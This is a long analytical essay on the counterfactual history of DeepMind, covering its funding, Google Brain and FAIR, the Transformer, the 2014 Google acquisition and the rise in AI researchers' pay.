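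The introduction is undisputed, and Yudkowsky also describes it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, but people disagree about how much followed from it. Some of his defenders say that profit would have led companies to AGI eventually, so warning people early was worth speeding it up a little. Others think the world was lucky to get DeepMind, because the alternative was AGI from a bank or a technology company with no interest in the dangers. One forum commenter objected that Yudkowsky never really converted Legg, and that the two came from the same small circle.

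Yudkowsky's introduction of Hassabis to Thiel probably made very little difference. Hassabis was speaking at a conference that Thiel funded, was at a party in Thiel's house, and had been rehearsing for a year. If Yudkowsky had stayed at home, Hassabis would almost certainly have introduced himself. Legg, who had won a prize from the Singularity Institute, could also have found somebody else there who knew Thiel.

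Altman's claim is stronger if we remove Yudkowsky's whole career rather than just one conversation. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that ran the Summit, and Thiel was one of its donors. Without the institute, there might have been no annual meeting in San Francisco where Hassabis, a London neuroscientist, could give a talk about AGI to Thiel. Hassabis would then have had to reach Thiel more slowly, or look for money among people who had never heard the idea. Yudkowsky also persuaded Tallinn, though Tallinn's money came later and mattered less.

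### Why the credit adds up to more than one lab

Altman credits Yudkowsky with getting DeepMind funded. Thiel's admirers can credit Thiel, and Hassabis's admirers can say that there would have been nothing to fund without him. All of them could be right, because a person's counterfactual effect is the difference between the world with that person and the world without, and the same outcome can depend on each of several people.

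We assume that a lab is certain to exist by 2012 if an introducer, an investor and a founder are all present. The table shows what happens when we remove them one at a time. In the middle columns nobody can replace the missing person, while in the last two somebody else might do the job. The numbers are invented, though the investor's 65% is close to the estimate for Thiel above.

| Person removed | Chance of a lab, no replacements | Effect of that person | Chance of a lab, with replacements | Effect of that person |
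|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introducer | 0% | 100 points | 95% | 5 points |
| Investor | 0% | 100 points | 65% | 35 points |
| Founder | 0% | 100 points | 10% | 90 points |
| Sum of effects | | 300 points | | 130 points |

If none of the three people was replaceable, removing any one of them would have meant no lab, so each has an effect of one lab. Adding these effects to get three labs is a mistake, because each measures the result of removing one person, not that person's share of a total. For the same reason, Yudkowsky could have been necessary and Thiel necessary too.

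The Shapley value divides credit for the lab into shares that add up to the whole. Each person's share is the average change their arrival makes across all the orders in which the three could arrive. If all three are necessary, the lab appears only when the last one arrives. Each is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit. This is a fair way to assign praise or blame, but it doesn't predict what would have happened without Thiel.

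The counterfactual effects of individual investors can also add up to less than one lab. If two investors are each eager to fund the whole round, removing either one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, even though the lab couldn't exist if both were removed.

Musk and Tallinn had almost no effect on DeepMind's actual founding, but Tallinn was one of the people who might have stepped in if Thiel had refused. With none of the three, the chance of a proper start within eighteen months falls from about two in three to perhaps one in two. The founders would have had to rely on people like Gammon, on Horizons investing earlier than it did, or on a rich believer such as Moskovitz. Their chances would have been much better if they had held out until AlexNet's success at the end of 2012, and by then Google and Facebook were looking for neural-network researchers too.

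## Whether Google or Facebook would have built an AGI lab themselves

The £2 million that DeepMind struggled to raise in 2010 would have been trivial for Google or Facebook. Both companies also had deep-learning teams before Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, so they didn't need Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman to interest them in neural networks. It is much less clear that either company would have told a lab to build AGI, or let its researchers spend years on reinforcement learning.

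### Larry Page's plans for AI

Larry Page, who founded Google with Sergey Brin, had been talking about AI since the company's early days. His father studied neural networks in the 1960s. According to Hodson, Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. In an interview from 2000, included in the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*, he called AI "the ultimate version of Google". He meant a search engine that understood everything on the web and could therefore answer almost any question. He added that Google was nowhere near having one.

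In February 2007 Page told a scientific conference that some people at Google were really trying to build AI on a large scale, according to *Larry Page Speaks About Marketing Great Ideas* (2007), a post on Google Operating System, an unofficial blog about the company. *Google and AI* (Modha, 2007) reports that, because compressed human DNA takes up about 600 megabytes, Page thought the brain's algorithms were probably simple and AI would depend more on huge amounts of computation than on clever programming. The argument is loose, because a brain also needs years of experience that isn't in the DNA, but it suited a company with so many computers.

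Ben Goertzel, Legg's former employer, gave a talk on AGI at Google three months later and looked for signs of such a project. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, Goertzel (2007) recounts from memory how Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, introduced him. Norvig joked that Page had asked whether Google shouldn't be doing something about "Strong AI". Norvig said he had therefore entered human-level intelligence in the company's planning software for 2030, after modifying the software because it didn't go that far, and that within an hour someone had scheduled a Macintosh version for 90 days later.

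Goertzel concluded that Google was making no serious effort at AGI, though it could start one at any time at trivial cost. In his view Google was good at coding and collecting data, while AGI needed people who thought deeply about how minds work. He predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, it would buy it rather than build it. Google's later purchase of DeepMind fits that prediction, but his reasoning has held up poorly. Good engineers with enormous amounts of data produced the language models of the 2020s, so Google's culture suited AGI better than he thought, even though nobody there had the job of trying to build it in 2007.

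Page's hiring of Ray Kurzweil is a better guide to what he might have done with an AGI enthusiast. Kurzweil was the futurist whose book had persuaded Legg that human-level AI might arrive by 2028. In July 2012, he told Page that he wanted to start a company to build a truly intelligent machine. Page replied that an outside company would struggle to get enough data and computing power, and suggested that he build the machine at Google. Kurzweil joined that December as a director of engineering.

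Page had brought Kurzweil, a believer in AGI, into Google more than a year before he bought DeepMind. But Kurzweil's group worked on understanding language, and one of its best-known contributions was to the short replies that Gmail suggests. Page's finance chief later described a comparison of AI with atomic energy, which suggests that Google's leaders expected much more from AI than improvements to email, but they had not yet organised a lab around that expectation.

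### How Google Brain began

Google's own deep-learning team started as a side project. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) describes how Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor consulting for Google, ran into the engineer Jeff Dean in an office kitchen in early 2011 and told him about Project Marvin. This was a small experiment with neural networks, funded by X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects. Dean worked on it in the 20 percent of his time that Google let employees spend outside their main jobs, and soon suggested adding Greg Corrado, who had a background in neuroscience. Before long the engineers were calling the project Google Brain.

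The team's most famous early result came in 2012, when Quoc Le, one of Ng's students, trained a network on millions of unlabelled still frames from YouTube. The network had more than a billion connections, about a hundred times as many as any publicised before. Like the network that Lange and Riedmiller had trained in 2010, it learned by compressing each picture and then reconstructing it. As it got better at this, part of the network came to respond strongly to cats' faces. The team's work on speech was more useful to Google, since it brought the biggest improvement in quality in 20 years.

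None of this depended on DeepMind, which announced its Atari program only at the end of 2013. Le had taken up neural networks after reading two papers by Geoffrey Hinton in 2006, and Ng was already working on them at Stanford. Even the special chips that AlphaGo used came from Google's work on a product, speech recognition for Android phones. Dean worked out that if everyone spoke to their phone for three minutes a day, Google would need two or three times as many computers. To avoid constructing new buildings for them, the company designed a chip that did arithmetic less precisely but much faster.

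Google Brain was valuable enough to Google that it would have grown even without Hassabis. The head of X once said that Brain had covered all of X's costs. Brain had fewer than ten people when it moved from X into Google's main research division, but about a hundred by late 2016.

### Whether losing DeepMind caused FAIR

Facebook started later. Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab* traces the company's AI research to 2013, when Mark Zuckerberg, chief technology officer Mike Schroepfer and other executives discussed what would help it thrive over the next 10 or 20 years. Yann LeCun told the NYU Center for Data Science that Facebook then asked him and Yoshua Bengio, both deep-learning pioneers, for advice on getting into the field.

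By 20 September 2013 Facebook had a team of eight that had only recently started work, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook Chases Google’s Deep Learning with New Research Group*. Schroepfer said one obvious use was to choose better posts for each user's news feed. The team also planned more general research that it would make public, an engineering manager said in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook Launches Advanced AI Effort to Find Meaning in Your Posts* (2013). On 9 December Facebook named LeCun head of a new AI lab, which became Facebook AI Research (FAIR), and announced a partnership with New York University, where he kept a part-time post (Lever, 2013, *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab*).

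Facebook's talks with DeepMind, which included a dinner between Zuckerberg and Hassabis, took place that autumn. Facebook's eight-person team was already at work or just starting, so DeepMind's refusal can't have caused the company to take up deep learning. Google is a more likely cause, since Brain had been running for two years and Google had won an auction for Hinton's company the previous December.

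The failed talks may still have affected Facebook's hiring of LeCun in December. Once Zuckerberg couldn't have DeepMind, he had more reason to hire somebody famous and promise them freedom to do research. Facebook had long avoided research that wasn't tied to a product, and Schroepfer told Fortune (2020) that setting up FAIR was a big change. But Facebook had already consulted LeCun and said that it would publish general research. It would probably have hired him, or Bengio or someone of similar standing, by the middle of 2014 anyway, so losing DeepMind sped up FAIR by a few months at most.

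Baidu and Microsoft were also investing in AI. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had opened AI labs in China and Silicon Valley, and Microsoft was adding deep learning to its voice recognition, according to WIRED's *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014). Baidu made Ng its chief scientist in 2014, and by the end of 2016 he led 1,300 people there. Even without DeepMind, at least four companies would have had serious deep-learning research by 2014, which they wanted for speech, pictures, advertising and search.

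### Google Brain and the goal of AGI

Brain didn't advertise an interest in AGI, but that doesn't show it had none, because DeepMind didn't advertise one either. When Google bought it, DeepMind's one-page website described its aim as building "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms", as quoted in AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Yet its founders spoke openly about AGI to investors and job applicants. A fair comparison of the two labs has to consider what their researchers believed and how they chose their work.

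Some of Brain's researchers had large ambitions. Lewis-Kraus writes that the team was founded on the idea that neural networks might learn about the world as toddlers do and develop "something like human flexibility". Members who worked on translation believed that a machine that could translate fluently would be on its way to becoming a generally intelligent assistant. But when the team left X, it had only a vague idea of what its work might lead to. When an interviewer asked Corrado in 2018 whether AGI was close, he said that recognising images was a "tiny sliver" of intelligence and that researchers hadn't "even scratched the surface" (full answer in The Next Web's *Google’s top AI scientists*, 2018).

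Corrado's answer doesn't mean he thought AGI was a bad goal. Legg, too, had expected it to take until about 2028, but he saw that as a reason to start early, while Corrado seems to have thought the distance justified working on other things. DeepMind's researchers chose Atari games because a program that could learn many of them would be a step towards AGI. Brain's researchers usually chose a problem that Google had, such as speech or translation, and hoped solving it would also teach them something about intelligence.

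Brain also used a different method, mostly training its networks on large collections of examples, with no rewards. It took up reinforcement learning later. In 2016 Le and Barret Zoph used it to design new neural networks automatically, and Sergey Levine, whose Berkeley robots had learned to screw caps onto bottles, worked with Google on robots that taught themselves to grasp objects. Levine's research didn't grow out of DeepMind's, so Google would probably have been using deep reinforcement learning by 2016 or 2017 anyway. It would have been one of many methods Google used, and there is little sign that anyone at Brain would have worked on Go for years with hundreds of processors.

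### The Transformer

The Transformer is the best evidence that Brain mattered for AGI independently of DeepMind. Brain invented it while trying to improve translation. In September 2014 Le and two colleagues showed that one network could turn a sentence into a list of numbers, from which another could write the translation. The system struggled with sentences of more than about seven words. That same month Bengio's group in Montreal published a remedy called attention, which let the network use the original sentence again for each new word and give more weight to the relevant parts. Google rebuilt its translation service around neural networks in nine months and launched the new version in November 2016.

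These networks still read a sentence one word at a time, and each step could start only after the previous one had finished. The Transformer can process all the words at once, which suits chips that perform thousands of calculations in parallel. For each word, it calculates how relevant each of the other words is, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix information from those words. In the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", the network might work out "it" by putting a weight of 0.6 on "trophy", 0.1 on "case" and 0.3 on everything else (the numbers are invented). The new description of "it" then consists mostly of information about the trophy. The network repeats this process through many layers.

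Eight researchers, most of them at Google Brain and Google Research, published the Transformer design in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. They tested it mainly on translation between English and German or French. DeepMind had a small influence on the design, since the paper lists ByteNet, a DeepMind translation network, among earlier attempts to avoid processing text one word at a time, along with a network from Facebook. At least three companies were working on the same problem, so something like the Transformer would very likely have appeared in 2017 or 2018 without DeepMind.

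The Transformer's origin weakens the idea that progress towards AGI needed a lab aiming for it. The design, which is behind today's most capable systems, came from a research group that had time to work on a product team's problem. But Google didn't use the Transformer to attempt AGI, even though it had the inventors and the chips. OpenAI, whose goal was AGI, was the first to make a large Transformer popular with the public. So Google could have invented much of what an AGI lab needed without becoming one.

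### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

The clearest evidence of how Google's managers felt about an AGI lab comes from their arguments with DeepMind after they bought it. During the sale, DeepMind's founders had asked for unusual protection. According to Hodson, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was developed. One of Hodson's sources said all three founders sat on the board.

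It was a strange concession if Page had built Google to own AI. He may have wanted the team so much that he would accept almost any terms, or he may have thought AGI was so distant that promising to give up control of it didn't matter. If he wanted the team that badly, he presumably didn't think Brain could do the same job. Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google, said that Hassabis represented the future of Google's AI strategy, a striking claim given that Google already employed Dean and Hinton. But Harrison had reason to praise a company he was helping to buy, and he was not a scientist.

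In 2015 Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet. Page moved up to run it, and Sundar Pichai became chief executive of Google. DeepMind's founders saw a chance to gain more independence and spent the next two years negotiating for it. Pichai was interested in AI for Google's products and had doubts about AGI.

Hassabis and Suleyman were serious enough about separating DeepMind from Google to look for money elsewhere. They persuaded Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards the separation, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Mallaby's biography. Lawyers and bankers worked on the separation for three years. DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017 and lost £282 million overall, so Hoffman's pledge would have covered less than three years of losses at that rate. It would have run out sooner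 if other Alphabet companies had stopped paying the £54 million a year that DeepMind charged them.

DeepMind's founders proposed, among other things, giving the lab non-profit status, but Google refused to let it become independent. The most intense talks were over by the end of 2017, but DeepMind told its staff only in April 2021 that negotiations had ended, according to The Verge, citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

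Pichai had doubts, but in 2016 Lewis-Kraus reported that he thought Google's future depended on something like AGI. Lewis-Kraus's example was a version of Google Maps that a user could ask for a route to the airport with a stop to buy a present for a nephew. A more intelligent version would know the nephew's age and how much the user liked to spend. Such an assistant would be very useful, but it is much less ambitious than Hassabis's plan to solve intelligence and then everything else. If Pichai had been starting from nothing in 2015, he would probably have put more money into Brain and asked it to build the assistant.

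An AGI group without DeepMind's reputation would also have been an easy target for cuts. Alphabet's finance chief, Ruth Porat, had paused Google Fiber, the company's costly attempt to become an internet provider. Hodson found AI researchers privately wondering whether DeepMind would be "Porated" next. DeepMind had a legal agreement and AlphaGo's fame to protect it, as well as Page's sympathy. A handful of Google employees trying to build AGI in 2015 would have had only his sympathy at best, and he was no longer running Google day to day.

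More recent events suggest that DeepMind's independence depended on Hassabis. After he stepped aside in August 2026, three of its engineers said that power was shifting from London to California and that Google was gradually absorbing the lab, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). But the departures that month came from both sides of the merged lab. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean, who had led Brain for most of its life, was leaving with several colleagues to start a company. Google was under pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic by then, so competition may have contributed as much to DeepMind's loss of independence as Hassabis's new job did.

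### LeCun's aims for FAIR

Facebook's lab had a more ambitious stated goal than Google Brain. According to Fortune, LeCun set up FAIR explicitly to create human-like intelligence. That is close to AGI, a term LeCun has long disliked because he thinks human intelligence is specialised, so a machine that matched it wouldn't be "general". Jerome Pesenti, who ran both research and applied AI at Facebook in 2020, hated the term too.

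Their dislike of the term "AGI" would have mattered for recruiting, since somebody like Legg, who wanted to work with people who took AGI seriously, might not have felt at home in their lab. But we can't infer much about FAIR's research from that dislike, because LeCun wanted machines that could understand the world and plan, much as DeepMind's founders did.

Yann LeCun's view of reinforcement learning is a stronger reason to doubt that FAIR could have replaced DeepMind. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data was the cake itself, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was only the cherry on top. He argued that reinforcement learning gives a program little information from each attempt. A reward is one number, perhaps at the end of a long game, so it can correct only a little of what the program has learned. A program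 trained to predict the next frame of a video can be corrected against millions of pixels.

LeCun had a good argument, and language models later supported it, since they learn most of what they know by predicting text. Given that view, he is very unlikely to have built FAIR around Atari games or Go. The lab did work on games, including the Go program Darkforest, but Facebook gave that project only two main developers, even after DeepMind had shown what the approach could do. Without DeepMind, LeCun would have had less reason to fund that work.

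FAIR's staff might have changed LeCun's mind a little. Without DeepMind, his former colleague Koray Kavukcuoglu might well have gone to FAIR, and he could have brought Volodymyr Mnih or other friends interested in reinforcement learning. FAIR would have been a stronger lab and might have published a good Atari-playing program, but LeCun would still have led it.

### When Google and Meta adopted the goal

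Google first made AGI a goal for its whole AI effort in April 2023, when it merged Brain with DeepMind. In announcing the merger, Pichai spoke of developing "general AI" boldly and responsibly. Google had by then owned an AGI lab for nine years, and it made this change only in response to the shock of ChatGPT.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, took even longer. In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's long-term goal was to build general intelligence. He said its future products would need it, and that the best researchers wanted to work on the most ambitious problems. In June 2025, after Meta's Llama 4 models got a disappointing reception, he put the company's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun left later that year to start his own company.

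Google and Facebook adopted AGI as a goal about a decade after the sale of DeepMind, once language models had become popular and their rivals were already talking about AGI. They are unlikely to have done so sooner without DeepMind's example. They might have done so later if DeepMind's absence had also delayed the language models they saw as a threat.

Page is the main reason to give Google a better chance than Facebook. He had wanted AI since at least 2000, he hired Kurzweil after Kurzweil brought him a plan, and until about 2015 he could have funded a lab without anyone's permission. But he tended to wait for others to bring him plans. Without DeepMind, that person could have been Ng, Kurzweil or a founder with a company to sell. Vicarious was the obvious candidate, and Alphabet eventually bought it.

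Without DeepMind's founders, there is perhaps about a two in five chance that Google would have had a lab with AGI as its declared goal by 2018, more likely by buying one than by building it. The chance that the lab would also have made deep reinforcement learning a main method is perhaps one in five, because Vicarious, a lab Google might have bought, wouldn't have done so. For Facebook that chance is no more than one in ten, since LeCun ran its AI research and had already decided that learning from rewards would play only a small part in AI.

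## Whether the 2014 sale to Google started the bidding for AI researchers

The bidding for AI researchers began before Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind had itself bid for researchers, and lost, more than a year earlier. Google and Facebook both tried to buy DeepMind in 2013, and Google paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a company with about 75 employees and no product to sell. If that purchase had started the bidding, researchers would have stayed cheap to hire for longer without DeepMind's founders, and fewer would have left universities.

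### How Google came to buy the company

Elon Musk may have set off the sale by accident. He had invested in DeepMind and, according to *Book review*, bragged about it to Larry Page. In Mallaby's account, Page approached Hassabis in June 2013, and the two sides negotiated for much of the rest of the year.

Facebook then made a higher offer, and Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg. Hassabis turned him down because, according to *Book review*, Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. The story presumably comes from Hassabis and makes him look good, but it is believable because a lab with a twenty-year plan needed an owner who would stay interested that long.

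Facebook could also try to hire DeepMind's scientists without buying the company. Yann LeCun tried to recruit his former colleague Koray Kavukcuoglu, who would have cost Facebook far less than the whole firm. DeepMind's main weakness was that almost all of its value lay in its employees, who could resign.

Google sent Jeff Dean to inspect DeepMind's code, which was one of the few things an outsider could check because DeepMind had no customers or accounts worth studying. Besides the ethics board, the founders demanded a promise that nobody would use their technology for military purposes, and Google accepted both.

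Musk and Luke Nosek, DeepMind's champion at Founders Fund, tried to put together a rival offer. *Book review* doubts that Musk could have raised enough without Peter Thiel's support, and finds conflicting accounts of whether he or Google offered DeepMind more autonomy. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise computing power. Almost no private investor, however rich, could have matched that promise, because Google already owned the data centres.

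Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quotes a report by the news site Re/code that Page had led the deal himself and that Google was largely buying talent. The industry calls this an acquihire, the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff.

### What Google paid for each scientist

Mallaby writes that the price for DeepMind was initially based on how many scientists it had. There were 30 to 40, and at about $10 million each they came to $300–400 million. The founders asked for roughly twice that, $600–800 million.

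Google never announced what it paid. Re/code reported $400 million, while Slashdot's *Google Buys UK AI Startup Deep Mind* repeated a figure of more than $500 million from the technology news site The Information. Hodson gives $600 million, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* (2026) gives $650 million. Some of the disagreement may come from reporters confusing pounds with dollars, since £400 million was then worth about $660 million. The later figures are more believable, since Hodson had spoken to employees and investors. If they are right, the founders got most of what they asked for.

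Part of the sale price was for work that DeepMind's staff hadn't done yet. Hodson reports that the founders and early employees had to stay about five years to receive their full payment from the sale, and that Alphabet apparently extended this by two years for the founders. Hassabis's shares were probably worth around £100 million. A buyer who pays mainly for people needs them to stay, so the price per scientist partly covers several years of future wages.

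### The auction of Hinton's company

Google paid more than ten million dollars per scientist in an auction in December 2012, so that price was not new in 2013. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) describes the auction in detail.

That autumn Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, published their image-recognition program, AlexNet. Within days Kai Yu, a researcher at Baidu, wrote to Hinton, and Baidu soon offered $12 million for the three to work there for a few years. Hinton asked whether he could look for other offers first, and Baidu agreed. He realised that large companies would pay much more for a business than for three new employees, so he founded DNNresearch, which had no product and no plans to make one.

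Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind took part in the auction, which Hinton ran by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, where the field was holding its main annual conference. He didn't tell the bidders who the others were. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million. DeepMind offered its own shares instead of cash and soon dropped out. Microsoft left, came back and left for good at about $22 million. Google and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, when Hinton suspended the auction to sleep. By the next day he had decided to sell to Google without asking for more.

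The table compares the prices per person. For DeepMind, it divides the lowest and highest reported prices first by all 75 employees and then by only the scientists, assumed to number 35.

| Offer or sale | Total | People | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's first offer to Hinton's group, 2012 | $12 million | 3 | $4 million |
| Google's purchase of DNNresearch, 2012 | $44 million | 3 | $14.7 million |
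| Google's purchase of DeepMind, all staff | $400–650 million | 75 | $5.3–8.7 million |
| Google's purchase of DeepMind, scientists only | $400–650 million | 35 | $11.4–18.6 million |

Google therefore paid somewhere between a fifth less and a quarter more per DeepMind scientist than it had paid per person in Hinton's company. The 2012 price would have been higher if Hinton hadn't stopped the bidding. So DeepMind's sale did not start the idea that a deep-learning researcher was worth more than $10 million to a technology company.

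The DeepMind sale did extend that price to many more people. Hinton was one of the most famous scientists in the field, and his group had just produced its most important result. Most of DeepMind's 30 to 40 scientists were much less well known. In January 2014, an ambitious researcher could conclude that a team of good young people with one striking demonstration might sell for hundreds of millions, which nobody could have learned from Hinton's sale. This probably had the most effect on people deciding whether to start a company.

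DeepMind's bid in 2012 made little difference to the price Hinton got. In an auction with rising bids, the price depends on how much the runner-up is willing to pay, and the runner-up was Baidu. If DeepMind had never existed, three much richer companies would still have been bidding.

Metz calls the auction a "starting gun" for a global race. He was promoting a book about that race, so he had a reason to give it a dramatic beginning, but his account also offers evidence. Yu was content to lose because he thought the bidding had shown Baidu's leaders how important deep learning would be. On the flight home he met Li Deng, who had worked on Microsoft's bid, and both men realized that a competition had begun, although they couldn't discuss what they knew.

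Facebook wasn't at the auction, but it had an AI team of eight by September 2013 and hired LeCun that December. So at least four large companies were looking for these researchers before Google bought DeepMind. On 5 February 2014, ten days after Google confirmed the purchase, Fortune published *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (Kopytoff, 2014), whose headline treated the arms race as already under way.

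### Researchers' pay after the sale

If the sale changed the market, pay should have risen faster from 2014. DeepMind has to publish accounts because it is a British company, but the useful figures begin only in 2015 or 2016. The company also didn't state how many people it employed, so the staff numbers in the table come from Hassabis, LinkedIn and press reports.

| Year | Staff costs | Staff | Cost per person |
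|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Under £52 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2016 | £105 million | About 350–400 | About £260,000–300,000 |
| 2017 | £200 million | About 350, rising to 700 | About £380,000 |
| 2018 | £398 million | About 700, rising to 840 | About £520,000 |
| 2019 | £468 million | About 1,000 | About £470,000 |
| 2023 | £826 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2024 | £1,012 million | Unknown | Unknown |

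Becker's Hospital Review's *4 things to know about Google’s AI research costs* gives the 2016 cost and says it was more than double the previous year's. The 2017 cost and the staff numbers for 2017 and 2018 come from eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* (2019). The 2018 and 2019 costs come from The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*. For 2017 and 2018, the cost per employee in the table is the year's cost divided by the average of the staff numbers at the start and end of the year. eFinancialCareers divided the 2018 cost by the larger, end-of-year number and got about £478,000.

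eFinancialCareers also comments that pay was "basically doubling every year". The total was doubling, but DeepMind was also hiring fast. Between 2016 and 2019 the total rose about four and a half times, while the cost per person rose by something like 60–80%. The apparent dip in 2019 may not be real, because the figure of 1,000 includes staff outside Britain and dates from late 2020.

After that, the accounts are little help because DeepMind's staff now work for other Alphabet companies, which bill DeepMind for them. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 gives only the total charge, just over £1 billion.

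*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a short history of AI salaries, cites *The New York Times* for a widely repeated figure: DeepMind's staff costs were about $345,000 per employee when Google bought it in 2014. The figure fits 2016 much better. DeepMind's staff cost $137 million that year, which at $345,000 each would be about 400 people. That is close to the headcount Hassabis's own figures imply for late 2016, since he said a year later that the staff had doubled to 700. Dating the figure to 2014 could mislead anyone looking for a jump in pay that year, because it makes pay look very high already at the time of the sale.

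As far as the accounts show anything, cost per person rose most steeply in 2017 and 2018, three or four years after the sale and soon after AlphaGo's victory. Some of the rise could be a delayed effect of the sale, if rivals took time to raise their own pay. It could equally have come from the success of deep learning in products such as translation, which made researchers more valuable to every large technology company.

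OpenAI was then a new non-profit lab and had to disclose its highest pay in its tax filing. According to The Independent's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. Ian Goodfellow, whom it also recruited from Google, received more than $800,000 although he joined only in March, and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel received $425,000 for about half a year. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million* reports that OpenAI spent $11 million in its first year, including over $7 million on pay and benefits. The three men therefore received more than two-fifths of the pay budget.

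Sutskever's pay can be roughly compared before and after the sale, because he was also one of the three people Baidu wanted to hire in 2012. If Baidu's $12 million had covered three years and the group had split it equally, he would have earned about $1.3 million a year. On those assumptions, his pay in 2016 was about 40% higher. Hinton would probably have taken more than a third of Baidu's money, so the real increase may have been larger. Still, Sutskever could have earned roughly a million dollars a year before Google bought DeepMind.

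Well-known academics were also moving to companies before the sale. Hinton joined Google after the 2012 auction, David Silver left his university post for DeepMind in 2013, and LeCun went to Facebook in December 2013. Andrew Ng joined Baidu in 2014, after the sale, but he had already been consulting for Google in 2011. These are only four famous people, and a count of new PhDs going into industry would be a better test. But if DeepMind's sale had started the movement, the most sought-after professors should have moved mainly after it.

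Spending on AI companies grew quickly too. *Million-dollar babies* (2016), an article in *The Economist*, reports that technology giants spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010 (an average increase of about 32% a year). The article gives no figures for 2011 to 2014, so the growth might have begun with AlexNet in 2012 or with the sale of DeepMind in 2014.

### The much larger rise after ChatGPT

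Any jump in pay in 2014 looks small next to pay in the 2020s. Heise, a German technology news site, reports that the best researchers could earn over $10 million a year at OpenAI and $20 million at DeepMind. OpenAI had also offered retention bonuses of $2 million, and shares worth $20 million or more, to people considering joining Sutskever's new company. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* estimates that the best-paid researchers now earn more than $30 million a year, while a postdoc earns about $50,000. The $30 million figure is at least 15 times what Sutskever earned in 2016.

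Meta, formerly Facebook, drove researchers' pay up further in 2025 when it recruited for its new superintelligence lab. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer told employees that executives were "recalibrating" pay in response. OpenAI's stock awards had already grown more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion, more than its revenue that year.

Ordinary employees have gained as well. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British company spent £258 million that year on an average of 110 people. The cost per person was about eight times DeepMind's in 2016, though the comparison is rough because some of the OpenAI employees work in sales. Salaries averaged £794,000, and most of the rest was shares, whose cost to the company depends heavily on how investors value OpenAI.

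The evidence suggests that the bidding began in late 2012, spread to more companies and researchers in 2013 and 2014, and became far more intense after ChatGPT. No good pay figures exist for 2012 to 2015, so a modest jump in 2014 could have gone unrecorded. But Baidu first wrote to Hinton days after his paper appeared, when hardly anyone outside the field had heard of DeepMind, and that timing is hard to explain if the 2014 sale started the bidding.

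Without DeepMind, companies would probably have been paying researchers about as much by 2016, or at most six months later. Pay might have been slightly lower, because DeepMind's scientists would have been looking for jobs in the same market and one fewer lab would have been hiring. LeCun's approach to Kavukcuoglu suggests where some of those scientists would have gone.

The rise in pay matters more for any group that might have replaced DeepMind. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman started hiring two years before AlexNet, when neural network specialists had few rich employers to choose from. Their first round raised about £2 million, worth roughly $3.2 million at the time. In 2016 that would have covered Sutskever's pay alone for about twenty months. A similar group that started in 2014 could have found investors more easily, but would have needed many times as much money to build the same team.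 An AGI lab founded after 2012 was therefore likely to depend on a billionaire or a large company from the beginning.

### If DeepMind had stayed independent

Hassabis remembers being worn out by fundraising, which is compatible with Hodson's report that DeepMind had plenty of cash. Hodson's report is harder to reconcile with 24/7 Wall St., which writes that Hassabis was "facing a wall" in January 2014 because venture capitalists had gone back on promises of money.

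The broken promise in the story was probably Founders Fund's refusal to lead DeepMind's third round, which went ahead anyway. By January 2014 Hassabis had spent months talking to two of the richest companies in the world. He turned down the higher offer and insisted on an ethics board. This makes a financial emergency unlikely, but it doesn't prove that DeepMind was financially comfortable, because two eager bidders would have given even a nearly bankrupt company some bargaining power.

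DeepMind could probably have carried on independently for another year or two, but it could not have grown as it did under Google. Its staff cost nearly £1.2 billion from 2016 to 2019, not counting the cost of computers. In March 2014, Vicarious raised $40 million from investors including Musk and Zuckerberg, which was less than a third of DeepMind's staff costs for 2016 alone. OpenAI, an independent AGI lab with rich backers, spent $11 million in 2016, its first year, while DeepMind spent more than twelve times as much on staff alone.

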